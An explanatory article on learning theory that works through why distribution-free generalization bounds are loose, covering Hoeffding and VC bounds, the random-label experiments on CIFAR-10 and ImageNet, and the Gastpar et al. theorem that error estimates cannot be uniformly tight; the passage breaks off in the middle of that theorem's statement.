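# Why distribution-free generalization bounds can be loose on simple problems such as small image datasets

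## What is a generalization bound, and when is it loose?

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee, computed from training data, on how often a learned classifier will err on new data. In recent years researchers have proposed many such bounds to explain why large neural networks predict well on images outside their training sets. Most of these bounds turned out to be loose, meaning that the error rate they guarantee is far higher than the actual one. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of this looseness to the requirement that a bound hold for every possible source of data, and illustrates the point with half of an ordinary dataset of small images.

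### Data, classifiers and errors

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) introduces the problem with the task of deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. Each example is a pair made up of an input (the photograph's pixels) and a label (cat or no cat). The theory assumes that a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates these pairs, and that the training set consists of n pairs drawn independently from it.

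A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input. Its *training error* is the fraction of training examples it mislabels, and its *population error* is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, we can only estimate or bound the population error. The *generalization gap* is population error minus training error.

A learning algorithm takes a training set and returns a classifier. The *hypothesis class* is the set of classifiers it can return; for a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one classifier in the class. A distribution is *realizable* if some classifier in the class makes no error on it. An *interpolating learner* returns a classifier with zero training error whenever the class contains one. Large networks usually do this in practice.

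Many generalization bounds have the same form:

population error ≤ training error + complexity, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The complexity term is some measure of how much freedom the learner had, and δ is a small number such as 0.05. The probability is over the draw of the training set, so with δ = 0.05, at most one training set in twenty is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

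The simplest case has no learning in it. Suppose that somebody writes down a single classifier before seeing any data. Score each example 1 if the classifier errs on it and 0 if not. The n scores are independent, their average is the observed error, and their expected value is the population error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

P(|observed error − population error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

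The proof follows a pattern that Gorriz (2026) uses to build a family of bounds in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*. If Δ is the population error minus the observed error, then for any λ > 0, the event Δ ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(λΔ) ≥ exp(λε). By Markov's inequality, its probability is at most the expected value of exp(λΔ) divided by exp(λε). For scores between 0 and 1, that expected value is at most exp(λ²/8n). Setting λ = 4nε minimizes the resulting bound, which becomes exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

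Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The standard test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) each contain 10,000 images, so a classifier that errs on 2% of either one has, at 95% confidence, a population error below about 3.4%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin only to just under 2 points. With 100 images at 95% confidence, the margin is 13.6 points. The calculation does not depend on what the images look like or how the labels were assigned.

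### A classifier chosen from many

The calculation is invalid if the same examples are used both to choose the classifier and to measure its error. An algorithm that memorizes its training photographs and answers "no cat" to everything else has zero training error on any dataset, but its population error may be large. Nagarajan explains this failure in terms of bad samples, which are training sets on which a classifier's observed error is misleading. Every classifier has some, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that they are rare for each classifier taken alone. It does not rule out an algorithm that always returns a classifier for which the given training set is a bad sample.

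The standard remedy is *uniform convergence*: a guarantee that training error and population error are close for all classifiers in the class at once, which then covers whichever one the algorithm picks. For a finite class the guarantee follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Each classifier misleads by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). If the class has |H| members, the probability that any of them does so is at most |H| times as large. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets this total equal to δ and obtains

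ε = √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so choosing from a moderately large class adds little to the margin. With 30,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.3 percentage points for a class of 1,000 classifiers and 1.7 for a class of a million.

Suppose the class contains every possible *labelling* of a fixed pool of 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set, where a labelling gives each image one of two labels. There are 2^60,000 labellings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 41,600. With 30,000 training examples, the margin is √(41,600/(2 × 30,000)), or about 0.83. A learner with zero training error is therefore guaranteed to err on at most 83% of new examples, while random guessing would err on 50%. Bringing the margin below one half would take more than 83,000 examples, which is more than the pool contains.

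The union bound adds up failure probabilities as though no two classifiers ever failed on the same sample, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns that it tends to give very poor estimates for large finite classes. Sharper counting could not help much here, though, because the class contains a classifier that agrees with every training label and is wrong on all the other images in the pool. At least 30,000 images lie outside the training set. If all images are equally likely, this classifier therefore has a generalization gap of at least one half, and no margin that covers the whole class at once can be smaller.

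Zhao also gives a different argument for an interpolating learner on a realizable distribution. A classifier with population error above ε gets all n training examples right with probability at most exp(−εn), so with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits the training set perfectly has population error at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For small classes this is a large improvement, because the bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. For the 2^60,000 labellings the bound is 1.39, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

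### Counting labellings instead of classifiers

A class with real-valued parameters has infinitely many members, so a union bound over its classifiers is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different labellings that the class can produce on a finite set of inputs.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of that set. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a linear classifier in the plane draws a straight line and labels one side positive and the other negative. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a suitable line produces each of them. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can make the inner point negative and the outer ones positive. If the four points form a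 quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. The class of all labellings of 60,000 images has VC dimension 60,000.

The VC dimension is not determined by the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of classifiers on the real line that output the sign of sin(ax). They have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points.

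What makes the VC dimension useful is a combinatorial fact, the Sauer–Shelah lemma. A class of VC dimension k can produce all 2^n labellings of n inputs only while n is at most k; beyond that point the number of labellings grows no faster than a polynomial in n. On 30,000 points in the plane, straight lines yield at most about 4.5 trillion labellings, or roughly 2^42 out of 2^30,000. The proof of the VC bound compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Classifiers that agree on all 2n examples are then interchangeable, and the union bound has to run only over the distinct labellings. For a sample larger than k the result is, for every classifier in the class,

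population error ≤ training error + √( C·(k·ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class or the distribution. The margin is small when the sample is many times larger than the VC dimension. For networks of simple threshold units with p parameters, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most the order of p·log p, and concludes that the bound becomes informative only once the number of examples reaches at least the order of the number of parameters. Many networks in use have far more parameters than examples.

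### Loose, vacuous and tight

A bound is *loose* if it lies far above the population error and *tight* if it lies close to it. It is *vacuous* if it is no lower than the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally frequent labels and 0.9 for ten. Bounds are often both loose and vacuous, but a bound can also be vacuous and tight, such as a bound of 0.52 when the labels are fair coin flips and every classifier has a population error of 0.5.

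Gorriz's simulations show both kinds of failure clearly. A linear classifier with two features, trained on 200 examples of an easily separable problem, had a population error of about 0.0003. The VC bound averaged 0.907, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 3. Hoeffding's margin alone, which would be valid only for a classifier fixed in advance, was 0.087, so nearly all of the excess came from covering the choice among classifiers. A PAC-Bayes bound, whose complexity term measures how far a learned distribution over classifiers lies from one fixed in advance, gave 0.203. This is well below one half, so it is not vacuous, but it is still hundreds of times the true error. Gorriz then made the problem harder in steps until the classifier did no better than chance. The population error rose from 0.0003 to 0.501, while the VC bound remained valid but rose only from 0.907 to 1.000,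 so it hardly distinguished the easiest problem from the hardest.

A *distribution-free bound* holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of images and labels. This strong guarantee is useful because in practice nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs. It still requires that the examples be independent and that new data come from the same distribution as the training set, so photographs from a different kind of camera may not be covered. A bound can also be distribution-free without being tight. For example, "the population error is at most 1" is true for every distribution.

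Requiring a bound to be close to the truth in every case is a separate and much stronger demand. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is tight for every pair of learning algorithm and distribution. Such a bound would accurately estimate population error from the training set. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) study the general form of this estimation problem in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, and note that fresh samples would make it easy. The problem is hard because the same sample determines the classifier and must be used to evaluate it.

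### What a bound may depend on

Bounds differ in what information their complexity term uses, and this largely determines which cases they can distinguish. The table lists common types, most of them from a survey by Gastpar and colleagues.

| Information in the complexity term | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis class and sample size | VC bound |
| Class and training inputs | Rademacher complexity: how well the best classifier in the class can match random labels on the training inputs |
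| Learned classifier | Norm bounds: for instance, the sum of the squared weights of a network |
| Learned classifier, training inputs and labels | Margin bounds: how far the training examples lie on the correct side of the decision boundary |
| Learned classifier, training inputs and labels | Sharpness measures: how much random noise the weights tolerate before training error passes a threshold |
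| Learning algorithm | Stability bounds: how much the output changes when one training example changes |
| Learning algorithm and distribution | Information-theoretic bounds: how much the learned classifier reveals about the training set |

The labels can also affect a bound indirectly. A norm of the weights contains no label, but training on different labels usually leads to different weights and so a different norm. The VC dimension is fixed before any data arrive, so the labels cannot affect it. Gastpar and colleagues treat every type of bound in the table down to the sharpness measures as independent of both algorithm and distribution, because neither appears in the formulas. They acknowledge that other researchers may classify some of these bounds differently.

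How much information a bound should use depends on its purpose. Nagarajan sees no objection to predicting a finished classifier's error with data that the learner never had, and a held-out test set works well for this. On the traditional view that Nagarajan describes, a bound meant to explain why learning succeeded should use no more information than the learner had. Most bounds in the table meet that restriction.

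### Overparameterized settings

Discussions of loose bounds usually concern *overparameterized* models. The term most often means that a model has many more adjustable parameters than training examples. It can also mean that the model can fit any labels on a set of inputs much larger than the training set, or that its VC dimension is well above the sample size. A class that can fit any labels on m inputs has a VC dimension of at least m, so the second meaning implies the third. A large parameter count also implies a large VC dimension for many neural networks, but not in general. A stack of purely linear layers represents exactly the same classifiers as a single linear layer, and so has the same VC dimension, despite having a very different number of parameters. The sine classifiers have an infinite VC dimension with only one parameter.

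Gastpar and colleagues prefer to define overparameterization without mentioning parameters. Their definition uses a hypothesis class and a finite collection of realizable distributions. One distribution is chosen uniformly at random from the collection, and n training examples are drawn from it. The setting is overparameterized, at levels α and β, if no algorithm achieves a population error below α with probability at least 1 − β over both random choices. In other words, so many classifiers fit the training data and disagree elsewhere that no method of choosing among them works across the collection. A VC dimension well above the sample size produces such a setting, because one can build the collection from all labellings of a shattered set. The new definition also covers classes that fall just short of the older ones. For example, a class that can produce every labelling of a large set except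 one does not shatter that set, but ruling out one labelling hardly helps a learner.

Under this definition, overparameterization is a property of the class together with the distributions allowed. Even the largest network is not overparameterized if only one distribution is allowed, because an algorithm can ignore its data and always return the right classifier for that distribution. But if all 2^60,000 labellings of the pool of 60,000 images are allowed, any algorithm given 30,000 examples can only guess the labels of images it has not seen. Whether a network trained on real photographs is in an overparameterized setting therefore depends on which labellings of those photographs we consider possible.

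## Why must a bound that ignores the labels allow for random guessing?

Some complexity terms, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, do not use the training labels. If a learner can fit random labels, a distribution-free bound with such a term cannot guarantee an error below that of random guessing, however easy the actual problem is.

### The argument in steps

Take a bound of the usual form, population error ≤ training error + C, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution. Suppose C is a *label-independent complexity measure*, meaning that changing the training labels does not change its value. It may depend on the class, the sample size, the training inputs and the learning algorithm. Suppose also that there are two possible labels and that the learner reaches zero training error whatever the training labels are.

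1. Keep the distribution of images and replace every label with a fair coin flip. Nothing in an image now predicts its label, so every classifier has a population error of exactly 1/2.
2. The learner still fits its training set perfectly. Its training error is 0, so its generalization gap is 1/2.
3. The bound has to hold for this distribution too, so C is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ.
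4. Now restore the true labels. The images come from the same distribution as before and C does not depend on the labels, so C is still at least 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound for the true labels is therefore vacuous, even if the learned classifier misclassifies only one new image in a thousand. With k equally frequent labels, the same steps give 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for ten classes. The argument also applies when the learner fits random labels imperfectly. If its training error on random binary labels is t, then C must be at least 1/2 − t. If the learner cannot fit random labels at all, t is close to 1/2 and this lower limit on C is close to 0.

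No classifier can predict coin-flip labels without error, so a bound proved only for realizable distributions does not have to cover them. But if we flip one coin for each image in the earlier pool of 60,000 and keep the labels fixed, the distribution is realizable, because the class contains every labelling of the pool. The learner still has to guess the labels of unseen images, so the argument applies to these bounds too.

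### An example on a line

In *Same Model, Same Optimizer – Different Generalization*, Gonon (2026) illustrates the argument with one-dimensional data. The inputs are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and each input's true label is its sign. Gonon then corrupts a fraction p of the labels by replacing each with a coin flip. About half of the flips give the original label, so only about p/2 of the labels change.

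The best classifier still answers with the sign of the input. It is wrong half the time on the corrupted fraction and never wrong on the rest, so its population error is

p · 1/2 + (1 − p) · 0 = p/2.

With 40% corruption, for instance, no classifier can have an error below 20%.

A linear model could not fit such data, because its output changes sign at most once along the line. Gonon used a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Each unit outputs max(0, wx + b), which has a kink at x = −b/w, so the network's output can have up to 1,024 kinks, more than enough to change sign between neighbouring points in a training set of 32. Gonon trained the network at eleven levels of corruption, from p = 0 to p = 1, with the same optimizer and settings each time. Each run stopped once the network labelled all 32 points correctly, and Gonon then estimated the population error on 1,000 fresh points.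 The network fitted its training points at every level of corruption, but its population error depended on p.

Gonon puts the generalization gap at about p/2, but this is the lowest gap possible for a perfect fit. A network that reproduces corrupted labels may also give wrong answers near those points. For example, at p = 0.4, a rule that copied the label of the nearest training point would err about 32% of the time, because either the copied label or the new one may be corrupted (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

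At p = 1 the gap is exactly 1/2. At p = 0 the network needs only one boundary, between the largest negative and the smallest positive training input. With 32 points, these two inputs are on average about 6% of the interval apart, so a network that changes sign once misclassifies at most about 6% of new points on average. Because the architecture, optimizer and input distribution are the same in both cases, a label-independent complexity term that is valid at p = 1 must also be at least 1/2 at p = 0.

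### The random-label experiments of 2016

The argument applies to image classifiers only if networks trained by ordinary methods fit random labels. A network's class may contain classifiers that fit them, but training might never find one. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that networks can fit random labels even when trained on natural data with stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time). This contradicted what Zhao describes as the "tempting hope" that the data and the training method would together prevent it.

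Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained several standard networks on the true labels, then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every training label with a randomly chosen class. The table gives results without regularization, which refers to techniques meant to discourage overfitting. All four networks had zero training error on the true labels.

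| Network | Number of weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

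A complexity term that ignores the labels must therefore be at least about 0.89 for each of these networks. Their gaps on the true labels ranged from about 0.14 to 0.49.

The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network, again without regularization, learned 95.20% of the random training labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, which is about chance. The gap between its training and test accuracy was about 95 percentage points. When trained on the true labels, the same network had a training error of 0.47% and a test error of 40.20%, but a bound that adds a label-independent term to the training error could not have guaranteed a test error below about 95.6% for it.

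Zhang and colleagues also tested partly random labels on CIFAR-10, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. They evidently learned whatever pattern remained in the labels and memorized the exceptions. The networks also perfectly fitted images whose pixels had been shuffled separately for each image, and images of pure Gaussian noise. They started to converge on these sooner than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

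In most cases, the networks could still fit random labels when regularized, so regularization does not block the argument. Inception and the networks without convolutions fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, with both weight decay and dropout (which disables random units during training), Inception learned 91.18% of the random labels. The exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay, so the argument does not apply to that combination. On true labels, regularization helped but was not essential. Random cropping and weight decay together reduced Inception's test error on CIFAR-10 from 14.25% to 10.95%.

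These experiments are now a decade old, and later authors have mostly debated what they imply. A revised version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), turned the design into a general test for measures of generalization. A measure fails if it has the same value on natural and randomized data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) agree in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the results rule out one popular explanation, that training reaches only a small and simple part of the class. If it did, the training error on random labels would have stayed high. They add that the results do not contradict classical theory. The classical theorems give the conditions under which a guarantee is possible for all distributions at once, and a very rich class may still do well on a restricted collection of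 distributions without that guarantee.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks are not special in this respect. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training examples, can also fit CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well, though its accuracy falls as more labels are altered. Even a polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise and still describe simple data sensibly if the fitting procedure penalizes high-order terms more than low-order ones. Wilson accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain this behavior, but argues that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are decades old, can.

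Other researchers have asked what a network learns when it fits noise. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjecture that a trained network can be split into a simple component that makes the predictions and a complex one that fits the training data perfectly but hardly affects predictions on new data. Maennel and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that training on random labels can teach a network something useful about the images, though networks first trained this way learned a later task on fresh images sometimes better and sometimes worse. This does not affect the argument, because a network's error on new random labels is at chance level whatever it has learned about the images.

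### VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and stability

For the VC dimension, the argument can be made without experiments. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The construction uses d weights to project each input to a single number, with the weights chosen so that no two inputs get the same number. It sorts the inputs by these numbers and gives each input a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below that input's number. Each unit outputs zero on every input that comes before its own, so the output weights can be set in order, each correcting the network's output on one more input without changing its output on the earlier ones. The n thresholds and n output weights account for the remaining 2n weights.

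For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values each, this comes to 102,352 weights. A network of this form has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the VC bound guarantees nothing for a sample of that size.

Rademacher complexity looks more promising because it depends on the actual training images. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent fair coin flips with the same two values. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H on inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

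R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over the coin flips. The sum counts agreements between the classifier and the coin flips minus disagreements, so R measures how well the best classifier in the class can match random labels on these inputs.

A class with only one classifier has R = 0, because its agreements and disagreements balance on average. A class with two constant classifiers, "always +1" and "always −1", has R of about 0.08 on 100 inputs, because one of them matches whichever sign is more frequent. If the class can produce every sign pattern on the inputs, then for every outcome of the coin flips some classifier matches all n of them. The sum is then n, so the maximum is always 1 and R = 1.

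R does depend on the inputs. For straight lines in the plane, R = 1 on three points that form a triangle. If the three points lie on one line, no classifier can give the middle point one sign and the outer two the other. This rules out two of the eight sign patterns. On each of those two, the best classifier gets two points right and one wrong, which scores 1/3, so R = (6 × 1 + 2 × 1/3)/8, or about 0.83.

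The labels, by contrast, have no effect, even if one starts from the errors that a classifier makes on the labelled data. The error of h on an example (x, y) is (1 − y·h(x))/2, which is 0 if the classifier is right and 1 if it is wrong. Multiplying by σ gives σ/2 − σ·y·h(x)/2. The term σ/2 does not depend on the classifier and averages to zero. In the other term, −σ·y is itself a fair coin flip, whatever y is. The Rademacher complexity of the errors is therefore exactly R/2 for every possible labelling. The standard bound uses twice this quantity:

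population error ≤ training error + R + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With R = 1, the bound allows an error of 100%, which is worse than the 50% that the argument requires. This is because a uniform convergence bound must hold for even the worst classifier that fits the training labels.

Using the inputs could help only if the networks could not fit random labels on real photographs. The 2016 experiments left the photographs unchanged, and the networks fitted random labels on them almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected R to be close to 1 for the corresponding model classes. They inferred this from results with ten possible labels, while the definition above uses two, but they saw no reason to expect a different result with two.

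They reached the same conclusion about *uniform stability*, the largest change in loss on any example that replacing one training example can cause. Uniform stability is a property of the learning algorithm rather than of a function class, but it also doesn't depend on the labels of the actual training set, because its definition takes the worst case over all possible training sets, including those with random labels. Weaker notions of stability do take the data into account.

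### Three meanings of label independence

So far, "label-independent" has described a complexity measure whose value does not change with the labels. Discussions of loose bounds also use similar phrases with two different meanings.

In one sense, a theorem ignores the labels if it assumes nothing about how they relate to the inputs. Gastpar and colleagues use this sense when they describe their image example as "without any assumption on the relation between the images and their labels". Such a theorem can still apply to bounds that make full use of the training labels, as theirs does. It rules out no labelling in advance, which doesn't mean that real labels are random.

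Labels are statistically independent of inputs when P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y). This is a property of a distribution, and random labels have it by construction. *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning* (2019) gives an example with twelve randomly labelled objects, eight for training and four for testing. A rule based on whether an object is filled in fits all eight training labels by chance, but is wrong on half of the test objects.

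A theorem with no assumptions about labels must cover the case in which labels and inputs are statistically independent, and a complexity measure that does not use the labels cannot be large in that case and small in others. If either condition changes, the conclusion no longer follows. A theorem restricted to distributions in which nearly identical images share a label would not have to cover random labels, so its complexity term could ignore the labels and still be small. A margin bound assumes nothing about the labels but does use them, so its value can differ between true and random labels.

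### Measures that depend on the trained weights

The argument also may not apply to a complexity measure computed from the trained weights. The labels affect such a measure through the weights, so it may be large for random labels and small for true ones, in which case step 4 fails.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) includes a toy dataset for which this is easy to calculate. A linear model with six weights learns from four examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share a sixth feature that always agrees with the label. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution puts a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four individual features, for a sum of 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8. It predicts the correct sign on a fifth, held-out example.

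Flipping two of the four training labels without changing the inputs makes the shared feature agree with the label in two cases and disagree in the other two, so it gets a weight of zero. Each individual feature gets a weight of +1 or −1, and the prediction for the fifth example is zero, which favours neither label. The sum of squared weights rises fivefold to 4, but the model's Rademacher complexity on these four inputs stays at 1 because the model can fit every labelling of them.

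Real networks show similar differences. According to a post on the Alignment Forum (2026), networks trained on real labels tended to have larger margins and lower spectral norms (a measure of how much a layer can stretch its input) than networks trained on random ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how closely the weight changes from different training examples align during training, and found very different values on real and random data for several common image networks.

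The argument is also limited in what it shows about the true distribution. Winston (2022), in *Can uniform convergence bounds work given best-possible data assumptions?*, points out that the random-label experiments refute uniform convergence only when error is measured against the random labels. A network fitted to random CIFAR-10 labels agrees with the true labels on about a tenth of both the training images and new images, so there is almost no gap between its training and test error on the true labels. Refuting uniform convergence for the true labels would require networks that classify the training images correctly but most other images incorrectly. Winston expected that researchers could train such networks, but had not tested this.

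A useful measure must at least differ between true and random labels, but that is not sufficient. When Zhang and colleagues trained a kernel method (a linear model applied to transformed inputs) on MNIST, better preprocessing of the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A bound that increases with this norm alone would have ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order. The impossibility theorem of Gastpar and colleagues also covers bounds that use both the labels and the trained classifier.

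## Why can half of a small image set not certify a low error?

Unlike the coin-flip argument, the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues also covers complexity measures that use the training labels or the trained weights. If a set of 60,000 images can have any labels, the same training set and classifier can occur whether the classifier is right on every image or wrong on about 30% of them. Any error estimate computed from the training set and classifier is the same in both cases, so it is far from the true error in at least one.

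### Estimators and tight bounds

An *estimator* is a function E(h, S) that takes a labelled training set S and the classifier h that a learner produced from it, and outputs an estimate of the population error of h. It can be any function of these inputs, with no limit on computing time. For example, it can use every weight of a network, the margins on the training images or the sharpness of the solution. It is not given the distribution, the learning algorithm or any further data.

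Gastpar and colleagues call a hypothesis class *estimable* with accuracy ε, failure probability δ and sample size n if some function E satisfies

|E(A(S), S) − population error of A(S)| < ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

for every learning algorithm A that returns classifiers from the class and for every realizable distribution. Here A(S) is the classifier that A returns when trained on S. The same E has to work for all of these algorithms and distributions. An estimator that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so the question is how much better than that one can do.

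Being able to estimate the error accurately is nearly equivalent to having a uniformly tight bound on it. If a bound is valid and at most ε too high, with probability at least 1 − δ, then its value is an estimate with accuracy ε. So if no estimator reaches accuracy ε, no bound computed from h and S is uniformly tight to within ε. Conversely, adding ε to an estimate with accuracy ε gives an upper bound that is at most 2ε too high. For example, if an estimate of 10% is accurate to within 3 percentage points, the true error is between 7% and 13%, so 13% is a valid upper bound that is at most 6 points too high.

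The definition requires tightness only on realizable distributions. This makes a negative result stronger, because a bound that is not uniformly tight on realizable distributions cannot be uniformly tight on all distributions.

### Four photographs, two of them seen

Suppose that only four photographs exist, all equally likely, and that each is labelled "cat" or "no cat". The hypothesis class contains all 16 labellings. The training set consists of photograph 1, labelled "cat", and photograph 2, labelled "no cat". The learner returns the classifier that answers "cat" for photographs 1 and 3 and "no cat" for photographs 2 and 4. Four of the 16 labellings agree with the training set:

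| True labels of photographs 3 and 4 | Photographs that the classifier gets wrong | Population error |
|---|---|---|
| cat, no cat | none | 0 |
| cat, cat | 4 | 1/4 |
| no cat, no cat | 3 | 1/4 |
| no cat, cat | 3 and 4 | 1/2 |

Each of these labellings produces this training set with the same probability, so nothing in the training set favors one over another. E(h, S) has the same value in all four rows. An estimate of 0 is off by 1/2 in the bottom row. An estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 in both the top and bottom rows, and any other estimate is off by more in at least one of them. An upper bound that is valid in every row must be at least 1/2, even though the classifier makes no mistakes in the top row.

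The proof has to show that failures like this one are common, because estimators and bounds are allowed to fail on a small share of training sets. An estimator that is wrong for this training set might still be right for almost all others.

### An informed learner and a guessing learner

The proof compares two learners. In the world of four photographs, the true labelling is equally likely to be any of the 16 possible ones, and two different photographs are drawn for training. The *informed learner* happens to have the true labelling built in and returns it. The *guessing learner* has only the training set and picks at random from the four labellings that fit it.

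Suppose that the draw gave photographs 1 and 2. The informed learner produces the training set and classifier in the example only if the true labelling is the one that the classifier represents, which has probability 1/16. For the guessing learner to produce them, the true labels of photographs 1 and 2 must be "cat" and "no cat", which has probability 1/4. The learner must then pick this classifier out of the four that fit, which also has probability 1/4, so the overall probability is again 1/16. The same calculation applies to every other combination of training set and classifier, so both learners produce every combination equally often.

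The informed learner never errs, while the guessing learner has a population error of 0 a quarter of the time, 1/4 half of the time and 1/2 the remaining quarter. Suppose an estimator is always accurate to within 1/8 for the informed learner. Its output is then always below 1/8. The estimator receives the same inputs for the guessing learner, so its output is below 1/8 there too. That is too low by more than 1/8 whenever that learner's error is 1/4 or 1/2, which happens three-quarters of the time.

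Theorem 1 of Gastpar and colleagues extends this comparison to any finite collection of realizable distributions D₁, …, D_T with true classifiers h₁, …, h_T, and to any number of labels. Write Pᵢ(S) for the probability of drawing the training set S from Dᵢ. The distributions need not make all training sets equally likely, so the guessing learner has to weight its guesses. Given S, it returns the classifier h with probability

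Σ_{i: hᵢ = h} Pᵢ(S) / Σⱼ Pⱼ(S).

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that h is the true classifier, if all T distributions were equally likely beforehand. A classifier that contradicts a training label gets probability zero, so the guessing learner is an interpolating learner. If all images are equally likely, as in the example, every labelling that fits the training set gets the same probability.

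With a distribution drawn uniformly from the collection, the probability that the informed learner leads to the pair (S, h) is

(1/T) · Σ_{i: hᵢ = h} Pᵢ(S).

For the guessing learner, we multiply the probability of S by the probability of guessing h:

(1/T) · Σⱼ Pⱼ(S) × Σ_{i: hᵢ = h} Pᵢ(S) / Σⱼ Pⱼ(S).

The sums over j cancel, and the two probabilities are equal.

In an overparameterized setting at levels α and β, no algorithm has a population error below α with probability 1 − β or more. This applies to the guessing learner as well, so its error is at least α with probability greater than β. The proof then takes four steps:

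1. Suppose that an estimator is accurate to within ε for the informed learner, except with probability γ. The informed learner's error is 0, so the estimate is below ε, except with probability γ.
2. The guessing learner produces the same pairs equally often. For this learner, too, the estimate is below ε, except with probability γ.
3. The guessing learner's error is at least α with probability greater than β.
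4. With probability greater than β − γ, the estimate is below ε while the error is at least α. The estimate is then too low by more than α − ε.

No estimator can therefore be accurate to within ε for the informed learner with probability 1 − γ and also to within α − ε for the guessing learner with probability 1 − β + γ. Setting ε = α/2 and γ = β/2 makes the two requirements identical and shows that the class is not estimable with accuracy α/2 and failure probability β/2. In the world of four photographs, α is 1/4 and β can be any number below 3/4. Every estimator is therefore off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 for some learner and some labelling.

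Gastpar and colleagues describe the informed learner as a constant algorithm, one that gives the same output whatever the data. They point out that anyone who knows this can easily estimate its error using Hoeffding's inequality. E cannot use this fact, because it has no input that identifies the algorithm.

The proof also works if the learner is not constant. The learner only has to return the true classifier whenever the training set is consistent with that classifier, and it can behave like an ordinary interpolating learner on any other training set. Such an algorithm is strongly biased toward one classifier, which happens to be correct. A theorem that places no restriction on the algorithm has to cover this case. The paper's Theorem 3 gives another negative result, under further conditions, for estimators that do take the algorithm as an input.

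### The calculation for 60,000 images

Theorem 2 applies this result to classes with a large VC dimension d. Take d inputs that the class shatters. For each of their 2^d labellings, define a distribution in which all d inputs are equally likely and have the labels of that labelling. Draw one labelling uniformly at random and then n training examples from its distribution. According to the theorem, no estimator meets both of these conditions:

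- For the informed learner, the estimate is within (d − n)/(4d) of the population error with probability at least 1/2.
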